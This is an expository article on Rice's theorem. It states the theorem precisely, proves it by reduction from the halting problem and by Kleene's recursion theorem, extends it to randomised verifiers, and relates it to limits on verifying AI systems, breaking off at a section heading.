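# Rice's theorem: exact statement, proof from the halting problem, and the conditions that AI verification claims must meet

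## Programs, the functions they compute, and the halting problem

Rice's theorem is a 1953 result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm can solve. For any behaviour that some programs show and others do not, it implies that no single tool can correctly determine for every program whether the program shows that behaviour. Here "behaviour" means only which outputs a program gives for which inputs.

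An app store gatekeeper could use such a tool. In an example from *Universality and uncomputability* (2019), a textbook chapter, the gatekeeper has the code of a new application, must decide whether to admit it, and wants to know at a minimum that it will not run forever. Møller and Schwartzbach open *Static Program Analysis* with similar questions, such as whether a program stops on all inputs and whether it can leak sensitive information to people who should not have it. Running the program a few times does not answer these questions. Møller and Schwartzbach note that testing can find errors but cannot show that there are none, because there are always more inputs to try.

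### A text and its function

A program, in what follows, is a finite text in some fixed programming language, which a computer can run on an input. Inputs and outputs are the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. This costs nothing, because a number can encode a document, a picture or a pair of other numbers. Here are two programs:

```
double_a(n):
    return n + n

double_b(n):
    total = 0
    repeat n times:
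        total = total + 2
    return total
```

The second program is longer than the first, contains a loop, and takes more steps as n grows. But both return 2n for every input n, so on input 7 both return 14. They therefore compute the same function, the one that pairs each n with 2n. A function in this sense is only a pairing of inputs with outputs, so it has no length, loops or running time.

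Questions about programs can likewise be about the text or about the function. The Open Logic Project's textbook chapter *Rice's Theorem* lists a few about the text: does the program have more than 150 symbols, or a "while" statement? An algorithm can answer these by reading the program. "Is the output ever an odd number?" is a question about the function. The two doubling programs must get the same answer to it because they compute the same function, but they get different answers to "does it contain a loop?" Rice's theorem concerns only questions about the function.

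Infinitely many programs double their input. Making `double_a` count to five before it does anything else gives a third program, making it count to six gives a fourth, and so on. The same method works for any program, so every function that has one program has infinitely many.

### Programs that never stop

Some programs, on some inputs, give no output because they never finish. The usual cause is a search with no upper limit:

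```
root(n):
    y = 0
    while y * y ≠ n:
        y = y + 1
    return y
```

Suppose a program tries 0, 1, 2 and so on until it finds a number whose square is the input, then returns that number. On input 49 it returns 7, and on input 50 it runs forever. Its function therefore has a value at 0, 1, 4, 9 and the other squares, and no value anywhere else. A partial function may lack a value for some inputs. A total function has a value for every input, and by convention it also counts as partial. A partial computable function is the input-output function of some program. Two programs compute the same function if they stop on the same inputs and return the same outputs there.

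At the far end stands the program that does nothing except loop:

```
never(n):
    while true:
        do nothing
```

A program that never halts on any input computes the empty function, which is undefined everywhere. The empty function is a partial computable function, and the proof of Rice's theorem uses it.

A competent programmer would repair `root` by making it stop once y * y exceeds n, but it is hard to know which programs need such a repair. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that a program in a strictly repeating loop is easy to detect, because it eventually returns to an earlier state and an observer who keeps records will notice. The hard cases never repeat a state. Their example is a program that searches for twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, and writes one more digit each time it finds a new pair.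 If the pairs run out, the program writes no more digits, but it never repeats a state because it keeps searching through larger and larger numbers.

### Numbering programs, and a program that runs the others

A computer stores a program's text as a string of digits, so each program corresponds to a number, called its index. Numbers that don't decode to a valid program are usually assigned one fixed trivial program, so that every number is an index. The function that program e computes is written φ_e (φ is the Greek letter phi), and φ_e(x) is its value on input x, if it has one. The list φ_0, φ_1, φ_2, ... contains every partial computable function, each of them infinitely many times. If a and b are the indices of the two doubling programs, then φ_a and φ_b are the same function even though a and b are different numbers.

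Once programs have numbers, one program can take another as its input, as compilers do. The most important case is the universal program, here called U, which takes an index e and an input x, decodes e into a program text, and carries out its instructions on x one at a time. If program e stops, U returns its output, so U(e, x) = φ_e(x). Programmers call this an interpreter. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave a section to "the universal computing machine" before any such machine existed, and *Universality and uncomputability* implements one in fewer than twenty lines of Python. The same chapter tells how John McCarthy wrote a Lisp interpreter in Lisp as an illustration for a 1960 paper. When his student Steve Russell proposed to run it, McCarthy objected that it was meant for reading, but Russell translated it into machine code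 anyway.

If program e never stops on x, then U never stops on (e, x) either, because U only carries out e's steps. No language in which every program stops can contain its own interpreter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* gives a short proof. Suppose U always stopped. Then the program d that computes U(x, x) + 1 on input x would always stop too. This d has some index k, so its output on k is U(k, k). By d's definition, that output is also U(k, k) + 1, which is impossible. If U can run forever, the contradiction goes away, because d does not stop on input k.

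### Decidable and semi-decidable

A yes-or-no question about numbers, or about programs represented by their indices, is decidable if some algorithm stops with the right answer on every instance. For example, "Does program e have more than 150 symbols?" is decidable because an algorithm can decode e into the program's text and count the symbols.

A question is semi-decidable if some algorithm stops with "yes" on exactly the instances where the answer is yes, and may run forever on the rest. "Does program e stop on input x?" is semi-decidable because an algorithm can run U on (e, x) and answer "yes" if the run ends. Observing a billion steps without a result doesn't show that the program will run forever, since it could stop on the next step.

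Anyone who could also confirm the "no" cases would have a full decision method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the logician Emil Post (1944) with showing that a question is decidable if and only if both it and its negation are semi-decidable. Given an algorithm for each side, we can decide the question by alternating between them one step at a time, because one of them must eventually produce an answer.

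This section uses the word "algorithm" informally. Computability theorists justify this with Church's thesis, the claim that a program in a standard language can compute anything a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. Under this thesis, "no algorithm does this" and "no program does this" are equivalent.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, given a program and an input, whether the program stops on that input. It is semi-decidable, since we can run the program and wait for it to stop, but it is not decidable.

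Suppose it were. Then somebody could write a program `halts(p, x)` that always stops, answers "yes" if program p stops on input x, and answers "no" if it does not. With `halts` in hand, anyone can write this:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) = "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

On input p, `contrary` calls `halts(p, p)` to check whether program p stops when given its own index, and then does the opposite. A program can take its own text as input, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source file. `contrary` is itself a program, so it has an index, c. Suppose it is run on c. If `halts(c, c)` returns "yes", `contrary` loops forever on c. If it returns "no", `contrary` stops on c. Either way `halts` gives a wrong answer, which contradicts the assumption that it never does. So `halts` cannot exist.

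This is a diagonal argument. Suppose a table has a row for every program and a column for every input, and each cell records whether that program stops on that input. `contrary` reverses the entries on the diagonal, where program p runs on input p, so its behaviour differs from every row in at least one cell. But if `contrary` were a program, its behaviour would have to match one of the rows, which is a contradiction.

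The argument assumes nothing about how `halts` works, so it applies to every candidate design. Pasting a candidate's text into the lines above produces a `contrary` on which that candidate fails. Adding a special rule for that case produces a new candidate, which has its own `contrary`. A candidate can also fail by never answering. If the run-and-wait method replaces `halts`, `contrary` on input c begins a simulation of itself on input c, which begins another simulation, and so on. `contrary` therefore never stops, and the method never reports anything. By Post's fact, since stopping is semi-decidable but not decidable, *not* stopping is not semi-decidable, so no algorithm can confirm every case in which a program runs forever.

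Strachey (1965) gave a proof that the halting problem is undecidable in a short letter to *The Computer Journal*. He called the result "a well-known piece of folk-lore among programmers" and said he had never seen a proof in print. Turing had told him one in 1953, but he had forgotten the details. Strachey's version uses routines that take no input. A routine P applies the supposed tester to P itself, goes back to the beginning if the result is that P stops, and otherwise returns.

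Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hamkins and Nenu found no halting problem in that paper. The word "halt" does not occur, and Turing's machines are supposed to run forever, writing out the digits of a number. Turing did prove, among other things, that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The familiar argument about halting appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" appears in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu still think a qualified credit to Turing is fair, because the framework was his and the printing problem is closely related to the halting problem.

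The result does not depend on Turing's machines either. In *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, Boyer and Moore (1982) proved it for programs in a version of Lisp by guiding a theorem-proving program, which checked the steps.

### Passing undecidability on

Once we know that one problem is undecidable, we can prove others undecidable by reduction instead of inventing a new diagonal argument for each. The proof of Rice's theorem is a reduction. A reduction of problem A to problem B is a total computable function f that turns each instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B with the same answer, so x is a yes-instance of A if and only if f(x) is a yes-instance of B.

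The printing problem makes a small example, which Hamkins and Nenu also use. Given a program and an input, will the program ever print an exclamation mark? To reduce the halting problem to this, take any program p and edit its text in two ways. Wherever p would print an exclamation mark, make it print a question mark instead. Then, just before every point at which p would stop, insert an instruction to print an exclamation mark. Call the edited program `mark(p)`. It prints an exclamation mark on input x if p stops on x, and otherwise it never does. Now suppose somebody had a program `prints` that decided the printing problem. Two lines would then decide the halting problem:

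```
halts(p, x):
    return prints(mark(p), x)
```

A correct `halts` is impossible, so a correct `prints` is too. The translation always finishes, even if p would run forever, because it edits p's text without running p.

The direction of a reduction is easy to get backwards. Post wrote that when P1 reduces to P2, "a solution of problem P2 immediately yields a solution of P1" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

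If P1 reduces to P2 and P1 is undecidable, then P2 is undecidable too. Reducing a problem *to* the halting problem therefore does not show that the problem is undecidable. For example, deciding whether a number is even is easy, yet it reduces to the halting problem by translating each even number into a program that halts at once and each odd number into `never`, which runs forever.

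## The exact statement, in terms of index sets

Take any class P of partial computable functions, for example the class whose only member is the doubling function. The index set of P, written I_P, is the set of all numbers e such that program e computes a function in P:

I_P = {e : φ_e ∈ P}

The sign ∈ means "is a member of". If P contains only the doubling function, I_P contains the indices of `double_a`, `double_b`, and every other program that doubles its input. If P contains only the empty function, I_P contains the indices of `never` and every other program that never stops, whatever its input. A property of functions can be treated as the class of functions that have it, so an algorithm that decides I_P takes any program and correctly determines whether its function has the property.

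Rice's theorem is then a single sentence, and *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) gives it in much the same form:

> If P is a class of partial computable functions and I_P is decidable, then I_P is either empty or contains every index.

The converse also holds, because an algorithm that always answers "no" decides the empty set, and one that always answers "yes" decides the set of all indices. So a property of functions is decidable if and only if it is trivial, which is how *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) states the theorem. Even for a task as simple as doubling a number, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program does it.

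Nontrivial means that I_P is not empty *and* does not contain every index. *Beyond the Turing threshold* (2026) and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy both use "or" instead of "and". With "or", every set of numbers would count as nontrivial, because no set is both empty and full. The theorem would then imply that even the empty set is undecidable, which is false.

### The same theorem for a set of programs

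Sometimes a question comes as a set of programs, with no class of functions in sight. Dantsin and Wolpert (2024), in *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks*, give a version for this case, which they go on to carry over to a type of neural network. They call a set S of indices extensional if it never separates two programs that compute the same function:

if φ_m = φ_n, then m and n are both in S or both outside it.

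The theorem now says that no nontrivial extensional set of indices is decidable.

The two versions are equivalent. Every index set I_P is extensional, because whether e belongs to it depends only on φ_e. Conversely, every extensional set S equals I_P, where P is the class of all functions that programs in S compute. Every index in S is in I_P by the definition of P. If e is in I_P, some program n in S computes the same function as e, so e is in S because S is extensional.

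Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem*, part of a mathematics library for the proof checker Lean, contains both versions. The unusual wording of the first makes the theorem's strength clear. If an algorithm decides whether a program's function belongs to a class C, and C contains at least one partial computable function, then C contains all of them.

### The version for languages

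Computer science courses often state the theorem for Turing machines that answer yes-or-no questions. Such a machine reads a string of symbols and then stops and accepts, stops and rejects, or runs forever. The set of strings it accepts is its language. *Undecidability* (2016), lecture notes from the University of Illinois, states the theorem for an arbitrary set of languages. If at least one machine's language is in the set and at least one machine's is not, then no algorithm can determine, for every machine, whether its language is in the set.

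This version loses the distinction between rejecting a string and running forever on it. A machine that rejects every string and one that runs forever on every string both have the empty language, because neither accepts anything. But the answer to "Does it halt and reject the empty string?" is "yes" for the first machine and "no" for the second, so the question is not about the language, and the theorem for languages does not apply to it. Swarthmore College's *Note on Rice's Theorem* lists this question as a property of the language, although the definition a few lines earlier excludes it.

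The question is still undecidable, and the version for functions proves it. If output 1 means accept and 0 means reject, the first machine computes the function that is 0 everywhere and the second computes the empty function. These functions are different, so a property of functions can separate them. The Illinois notes cover the lost cases with separate theorems, such as one for the set of strings a machine rejects and another for the set on which it halts. The version for functions covers all of them at once, since a machine's function determines each of these sets.

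### What Rice proved in 1953

Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem as a doctoral student of Paul Rosenbloom at Syracuse University. His 1953 paper, *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, comes mostly from his thesis and is about sets of numbers. In the paper, a partial recursive function (the older name for a partial computable function) enumerates its range, the set of all its outputs. The doubling function enumerates the even numbers, and the empty function, which has no outputs, enumerates the empty set. A set is recursively enumerable if some partial recursive function enumerates it.

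For a class A of such sets, Rice wrote θ_A for the set of all n such that φ_n enumerates a member of A. This is an index set, and his Lemma A is the extensionality condition that if φ_m and φ_n enumerate the same set, then θ_A contains both m and n or neither. Rice called the class A "completely recursive" if θ_A is decidable. "Completely" means that θ_A must contain *every* program for every set in A. He also defined a looser notion that requires only a list with at least one program per set.

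Rice states the theorem as Corollary B: "There are no nontrivial c.r. classes by the strong definition." The abbreviation "c.r." means "completely recursive". The strong definition requires correct verdicts on all partial recursive functions, while a weak one requires them only on functions that have a value for every input. Rice also explains that if some recursively enumerable sets have a property and others lack it, there is no "effective general method" for using a function that enumerates a set to determine whether the set has the property.

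To prove the theorem, Rice first showed that if A is nontrivial and θ_A is semi-decidable, then A must contain the set of all natural numbers. If θ_A were decidable, θ_A and its complement would both be semi-decidable, so the set of all natural numbers would have to be both inside and outside A, which is impossible.

Read literally, Corollary B is only about a program's set of outputs, not the whole function it computes. The program `root` from the previous section returns 0, 1, 2 and so on when given the squares in order, so its outputs are all the natural numbers. A program that returns its input unchanged has the same set of outputs, but it stops on input 50 and `root` does not. The set of outputs therefore doesn't determine whether a program stops on input 50. The index-set version covers this question, and it also implies Corollary B because a function determines its range.

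### Which questions the theorem covers

To apply the theorem to a question, we check that the answer depends only on the program's function, and find one program where the answer is "yes" and another where it is "no". In the first six rows below, the answer depends only on the function, so the last column just names the two programs. Several rows adapt examples from the Illinois notes.

| Question about a program | Does the theorem apply? | Reason |
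|---|---|---|
| Does it stop on input 0? | Yes | `double_a` does; `never` does not |
| Does it stop on every input? | Yes | `double_a` does; `root` does not |
| Does it ever return an odd number? | Yes | `root` returns 7 on input 49; `double_a` returns only even numbers |
| Does it compute the doubling function? | Yes | `double_a` does; `root` does not |
| Does it stop on input 0 and return 0? | Yes | `double_a` does; `never` does not |
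| Does it stop on exactly three inputs? | Yes | A program that stops only on 0, 1 and 2 does; `never` does not |
| Does it compute a partial computable function? | No | Trivial, since every program does; decidable |
| Does its text have more than 150 symbols? | No | Padding changes the answer but not the function; decidable by counting |
| Does it stop on input 7 within 300 steps? | No | A delay changes the answer but not the function; decidable by running 300 steps |
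| Does it stop when its input is its own index? | No | Two programs for one function can differ; undecidable all the same |
| As a Turing machine on a blank tape, does it ever move left three times in a row? | No | The answer depends on how the machine works inside; undecidable all the same |

The last two rows show that a question can fall outside the theorem and still be undecidable. The `contrary` argument proves that "Does it stop when its input is its own index?" is undecidable, since it only used `halts(p, p)`. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts the programs that stop on their own index as an index set, but a later example in the same entry shows that they are not one. In that example, a program with index n stops on input n and on no other input. Padding its text gives a program with a different index m that computes the same function. This second program runs forever on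 m, because m is not n.

The question about left moves concerns the parts of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols through a head that moves one square at a time along a tape. A slightly different question, whether a machine *ever* moves left on a given input, is decidable, as the Illinois notes prove. The test is to run the machine until it moves left, stops, or has read more blank squares beyond its input than it has internal states. In the last case, it has been in the same state twice while reading blanks, so it will repeat the same steps and move right forever.

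That method fails for three left moves in a row, because a machine can do any computation without making them. Given any machine, we can insert a step right and a step left after each of its moves, so that it never moves left three times in a row. We can then add three left moves just before the machine accepts. The new machine moves left three times in a row if and only if the old one accepts its input, and no algorithm can decide whether it does. For questions about how machines work internally, the notes contain rules of thumb but no general theorem like Rice's.

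The theorem is about sets of single indices, so it does not apply directly to a question about two programs, such as "Do programs d and e compute the same function?" But if we fix d as `double_a`, this becomes the fourth question in the table, which is undecidable. An algorithm that answered the question for every pair would also answer it for the pairs in which d is `double_a`, so the question about pairs is undecidable too.

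### What "undecidable" rules out

A question about programs is undecidable if no algorithm always stops with the right answer. An algorithm can exist even if nobody has found it. The Illinois notes give the example of whether the binary digits of π contain n ones in a row. If there are arbitrarily long runs of ones, the algorithm that always answers "yes" is correct. If the longest run has length N, the correct algorithm answers "yes" for n up to N and "no" for larger n. One of these algorithms is right, so the question is decidable even if nobody can tell which one it is.

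Useful tools remain possible if we give up one of the requirements. For example, a tool could confirm that a program has a property without being able to confirm that it lacks it. To check whether a program ever returns an odd number, we can run it for one step on input 0, then for two steps on each of the inputs 0 and 1, then for three steps on each of 0, 1 and 2, and so on. We limit the steps because a run on any single input may never end. This search will find an odd output if there is one, and otherwise it will go on forever.

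A tool can also abstain. For example, it could answer "stops on input 0" if the program's text contains no loops and no calls to other routines, and "don't know" otherwise. This tool always finishes and is never wrong, but it answers "don't know" for most programs of interest. Or a tool can make mistakes. It could run the program for a million steps and answer "never stops" if the program is still running, which is wrong for any program that stops later.

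Every tool for an undecidable question fails on infinitely many programs, by running forever, abstaining or giving a wrong answer. If a tool failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would produce a tool that decides the question. The theorem gives no estimate of how common such programs are among the ones people write.

### Some undecidable questions are harder than others

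Some undecidable questions are harder than others, and Rice's theorem does not determine whether a question is semi-decidable, as noted in lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College. "Does the program halt on input 0?" is semi-decidable, like the halting problem, but "Does the program halt on every input?" is not.

Rice's paper also describes a general way to build semi-decidable properties of sets. The method starts with a list of finite sets, which he called key sets, that an algorithm can write out. It then runs all programs in parallel and answers "yes" for a program as soon as its outputs include every element of some key set. Rice conjectured that every semi-decidable property of recursively enumerable sets arises in this way. Robert McNaughton, John Myhill and Norman Shapiro each completed the proof independently a few years later, according to the Illinois notes.

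An algorithm can therefore confirm a "yes" only from a finite number of observations, and the same holds for properties of functions. One observation confirms that a program stops on input 0. No finite number of observations can confirm that it stops on every input, because it might run forever on the next one. An algorithm also cannot confirm every "no", just as it cannot for the halting problem. So neither the question of whether a program stops on every input nor its negation is semi-decidable.

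The two questions still differ in difficulty if we have an oracle, an imagined device that correctly answers any instance of the halting problem in one step. One query to the oracle decides whether a program stops on input 0. To decide whether it stops on every input, we could query the oracle about input 0, then input 1, then input 2, and so on. We would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever if there is one, but otherwise the queries would never end. The second question remains undecidable even with the oracle, because stopping on every input lies strictly above the halting problem in the ranking of problems by difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes.

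## The proof by reduction from the halting problem

A verifier is any algorithm that takes a program and returns a verdict on whether it has some property. The usual proof of Rice's theorem shows how to turn a correct verifier for any nontrivial property of functions into an algorithm for the halting problem. No algorithm solves the halting problem, so no correct verifier for such a property exists. The conversion is much the same for every property, and "squares its input" is a good first example.

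### A verifier for squaring

Suppose somebody has written `is_squarer(e)`, which always stops. It returns "yes" if program e returns n * n on every input n, and "no" otherwise. Now take any program a and any input i, and ask whether a stops on i. From a and i we can write a new program:

```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return n * n
```

This is the wrapper program. Its input is n, while a and i are constants in its text. Whatever n is, t first runs a on i, throws away the result, and only then squares n. If a stops on i, every run of t reaches the last line, so t squares its input. If a runs forever on i, no run of t reaches the last line, so t computes the empty function. That means t squares its input if and only if a stops on i, and two lines decide the halting problem:

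```
halts(a, i):
    t = the text of the wrapper program for a and i
    return is_squarer(t)
```

A correct `halts` is impossible, so a correct `is_squarer` is too.

If a is the program `root` from the first section and i is 50, the wrapper is:

```
t(n):
    y = 0
    while y * y ≠ 50:
        y = y + 1
    return n * n
```

The loop never ends, so t computes the empty function. If we change 50 to 49, the loop ends and t squares its input. Both cases are easy to decide, but the loop could instead search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. Correctly deciding whether t then squares its input would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which is that no such number exists.

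### Case 1: the empty function lacks the property

Let P be any nontrivial property of partial computable functions, and suppose that V is a verifier for P. V always stops, and it returns "yes" on program e if φ_e has P and "no" if φ_e lacks P. The empty function either has P or lacks it.

Suppose it lacks P, as it does when P is "squares its input". Since P is nontrivial, some partial computable function has P, and we can pick a program b that computes it. The wrapper is now:

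```
t(n):
    run a on i
    run b on n and return its output
```

If a stops on i, then t returns whatever b returns and runs forever on inputs where b does, so φ_t is φ_b. This function has P, so V(t) is "yes". If a runs forever on i, then φ_t is the empty function, which lacks P, so V(t) is "no". Therefore V(t) is "yes" exactly when a stops on i.

### Case 2: the empty function has the property

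One example is the property "every output it gives is approved", where the approved outputs are, say, the numbers from 0 to 99. The program `never` gives no outputs, so none are unapproved, and it has the property vacuously. A program that does nothing also meets many safety requirements vacuously, because it never does anything they forbid.

If we picked a b that has P, as in Case 1, the wrapper would have P whether or not a stops on i. V(t) would always be "yes", and we would learn nothing about a. We therefore pick a b that lacks P, and again one exists because P is nontrivial. For approved outputs, b can be the program that returns 100 on every input:

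```
t(n):
    run a on i
    return 100
```

If a stops on i, t returns 100, which is not approved. If a runs forever on i, t returns nothing, so it has the property vacuously. A "no" now means that a stops, so we reverse the answer:

```
halts(a, i):
    t = the text of the wrapper program for a and i
    if all_approved(t) = "no":
        return "yes"
    else:
        return "no"
```

The same argument works for any P that the empty function has and any b that lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a shorter argument for this case, which swaps V's answers to get a verifier for the opposite property, "lacks P". That property is also nontrivial, and the empty function does not have it, so Case 1 applies.

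We can find out which case holds by computing V(never). We can then find b by running V on programs 0, 1, 2 and so on until a verdict differs from V(never). The search ends because P is nontrivial. So anyone who had V could build `halts` from it mechanically, without understanding P.

### Writing the wrapper without running it

The reduction needs an algorithm that produces the text of t from any a and i. We can start with a single program that takes a and i as inputs:

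```
w(a, i, n):
    run a on i
    run b on n and return its output
```

The first line uses the universal program U. To get the wrapper for a particular a and i, we add two lines at the top of w that set those values, leaving n as the only input.

Kleene's s-m-n theorem guarantees that this is always possible. For a program with m + n inputs, an algorithm s takes its index and values for the first m inputs. It returns the index of a program that takes only the other n inputs and computes what the original would compute with the first m fixed. In our case two inputs are fixed and one is left. If c is the index of w, then

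φ_{s(c, a, i)}(n) ≃ φ_c(a, i, n)

where ≃ means that both sides have the same value or neither has a value. The index of the wrapper t is s(c, a, i). Programmers call this operation currying or partial application. Carneiro (2018), in *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions*, proves a form of the theorem in Lean, for a function called `curry`.

The function s is primitive recursive, which means a program can compute it using only loops whose maximum number of repetitions is set before they start. Such a program always stops. Like `mark` in the first section, s only edits text.

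`halts` writes the text of t and gives it to V without running t. If `halts` ran t, it would run forever whenever a did. V may run t for a while, inspect its text, or do both, but by assumption V always stops.

### Where the proof uses each condition

One algorithm covers both cases:

```
1  halts(a, i):
2      b = a program with V(b) ≠ V(never)
3      t = the text of the wrapper program for a, i and b
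4      v = V(t)
5      if v = V(b): return "yes"
6      else: return "no"
```

The conditions of the theorem enter at different lines:

| Condition | Line | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The property is nontrivial | 2 | No suitable b exists. For "computes a partial computable function", V returns "yes" on every program |
| The language can express the wrapper | 3 | We may be unable to write t. If every program in the language stops, no t can run forever |
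| V gives a correct verdict on every program | 4 | V may abstain, run forever or make a mistake on t |
| The property is extensional | 5 and 6 | The verdict on t may differ from the verdict on b even though both compute the same function. For "has more than 150 symbols", it depends on the length of t |

The proof uses extensionality to compare verdicts on programs with different texts. The text of t differs from those of b and `never`, but if a stops on i, t computes the same function as b, so t and b must get the same verdict for any extensional property. If a runs forever on i, the same reasoning applies to t and `never`.

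Once we have b, the reduction calls V only on wrappers. So V would be impossible even if it only had to give correct verdicts on b, `never` and all the wrappers built from b. This argument doesn't rule out a verifier for a class of programs that excludes the wrappers.

### Which verifiers the proof covers

The proof relies only on the verdict V returns for a given program, not on how V reaches it, so it covers verifiers that read source code, run tests, or search for a mathematical proof. By Church's thesis, it also covers every other mechanical method.

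The theorem also applies to a verifier that is itself an AI. A neural network does arithmetic on stored numbers called weights, so the network and its weights together are a program. Training changes the weights, which produces a different program, but the theorem applies to that program too. Because the theorem is about algorithms, it does not by itself cover a person who follows no fixed method.

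Some verifiers are randomised, such as a language model that samples its words at random. They use random bits and may return different verdicts on the same program from one run to the next. If such a verifier always stops with the correct verdict, whatever the random bits are, it doesn't need them, because replacing them all with zeros would not change the answer. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) makes this point about randomised algorithms in general.

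Now suppose that the verifier R can make mistakes. R always stops, and on *each* program it returns the correct verdict with probability at least 2/3. We can turn R into an ordinary algorithm D that is always correct:

```
D(e):
    for k = 1, 2, 3, ...:
        for each of the 2^k sequences of k coin flips:
            run R on e for k steps, using that sequence
        if more than half of the sequences gave the same verdict:
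            return that verdict
```

R can use at most k flips in k steps, so each sequence is long enough. Suppose R uses three flips on some program and returns the wrong verdict for two of the eight possible outcomes. Once k is large enough for every run to finish, three quarters of the sequences give the correct verdict, and D returns it.

D cannot return a wrong verdict, because at most a third of the sequences of any length can lead to one. D also always stops, because as k grows, the share of sequences that give the correct verdict approaches the probability that R is correct, which is more than one half. So D would decide P, which the proof has already ruled out. D may be much slower than R, since the number of sequences doubles with each flip, but decidability does not depend on speed.

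*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024) proves a more general result and applies it to checking an AI's answers. In that version the machine may run forever for some sequences of coin flips, as long as it gives the right answer with probability above 1/2 on each input. The limit of 1/2 is the best possible for yes-or-no questions, because a verifier that ignores the program and flips one fair coin is correct with probability exactly 1/2 on every input.

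The probability is over the verifier's coin flips, separately for each program. A verifier that is always correct on 99% of some collection of programs and always wrong on the other 1% does not meet the condition, because more coin flips would not help on that 1%.

The coins' probability of heads must also be a computable number, meaning that an algorithm can produce its digits. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, presents a paper on this by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro. If the probability is computable, a machine with the coin can list only sets that a machine without it can list. This fails if the probability is not computable. Its digits could encode answers to the halting problem, for example, and a machine could estimate them from the share of heads in a long series of flips. A fair coin encodes no such information, since 1/2 is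 computable.

*Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (Rumyantsev and Shen, 2013) gives a short proof that if a randomised machine prints one particular infinite sequence with probability above zero, then an ordinary algorithm can compute that sequence. The correct verdicts on programs 0, 1, 2 and so on form a particular sequence that no algorithm can compute. So a randomised machine that prints a verdict on every program in turn has probability zero of getting all of them right.

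To see why, suppose the machine had some probability ε > 0 of printing the whole correct sequence. Choose a fraction r with r < ε < 2r. The probability that the output starts with the first j correct verdicts falls towards ε as j grows, so it eventually drops below 2r. We write the verdicts up to that point into an algorithm. From there, the correct next verdict always keeps the probability above r. The wrong verdict cannot also do so, because the two probabilities would then add up to more than 2r. The algorithm therefore simulates the machine on more and more sequences of flips until the probability of one of the two continuations passes r, then prints that verdict. Repeating this gives the entire sequence.

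### A program that a given verifier misjudges

The reduction shows that no verifier for P is correct on every program. A second proof takes any proposed verifier and constructs a program that it misjudges. This proof uses Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938:

> If f is a total computable function, then there is an index n such that φ_n = φ_{f(n)}.

We can think of f as an automatic editor that turns every program into another one. Whatever the edits are, at least one program computes the same function before and after. For example, f(n) = n + 1 changes every number, but by the theorem some two programs with consecutive indices compute the same function.

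To prove the theorem, let g(x) be the index of this program:

```
on input y:
    run program x on x
    if it stops with output z:
        run program z on y and return its output
```

By the s-m-n theorem, g is total and computable, because writing this program does not require running program x. The composition f∘g is therefore also total and computable, so some program k computes it. Let n = g(k). On input y, program n first runs program k on k, which stops with output f(g(k)) = f(n). It then runs program f(n) on y and returns the result, so φ_n = φ_{f(n)}.

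The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the logician Robert Soare, who calls this proof "very short but mysterious". *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory* (2024) traces the theorem to the lambda calculus, a formal language in which functions can take functions as inputs. Kleene found it there, where it arises naturally, and then translated it into computability theory.

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a program use its own index, so we can write "the index of this program" in pseudocode without circularity. Take a program text with a blank in it, and let f(e) be the index of the program we get by writing e into the blank. Applied to f, the theorem gives an n for which program n computes the same function as the text with n in the blank.

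For a proposed squaring verifier, the misjudged program is:

```
misjudged(n):
    e = the index of this program
    if is_squarer(e) = "yes":
        return n * n + 1
    else:
        return n * n
```

`is_squarer` gives the wrong answer on this program whether it returns "yes" or "no". If it returns "yes", the program returns n * n + 1 instead of squaring its input, and if it returns "no", the program squares its input.

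For any other nontrivial property P, we replace the first return line with a program that lacks P and the second with one that has P. The proof needs no separate case for the empty function and does not use the halting problem. Carneiro proves Rice's theorem this way in Lean, then uses it with the property "stops on input 0" to derive the undecidability of the halting problem. *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020), a set of lecture notes, leaves the step from the recursion theorem to Rice's theorem as an exercise.

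`misjudged` must run only the branch it selects, because the program in the other branch might run forever. Ordinary programming languages work like this, but Carneiro had to establish it for the formal definition of partial computable functions, where the obvious way to build an "if" statement could get stuck on the branch it should ignore. Carneiro solves this by computing the index of the chosen program first and then running only that program.

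The same construction applies to verifiers that do not always give a verdict. If `is_squarer` returns "don't know" on `misjudged`, the program takes the second branch and squares its input, so the verifier has failed to recognize a correct squaring program. If `is_squarer` runs forever on `misjudged`, then `misjudged` also runs forever on every input, so it is not a squaring program, but the verifier never returns that verdict.

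The reduction also yields a program that V misjudges, as noted in a handout on Rice's theorem from East Carolina University. In Case 1, F is a program that takes any program p and builds the wrapper that runs p on p and then behaves like b. F gives this wrapper to V, loops forever if the verdict is "yes", and stops if it is "no". When p is F itself, the wrapper runs F on F. If V returns "yes" on this wrapper, F loops forever on F, so the wrapper computes the empty function and lacks P. If V returns "no", F stops on F, so the wrapper computes φ_b and has P.

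In both constructions, the misjudged program contains a copy of the verifier and calls it. Anyone can therefore write a misjudged program mechanically, given the verifier's code, one program that has P, and one that lacks it.

### Rice's own route

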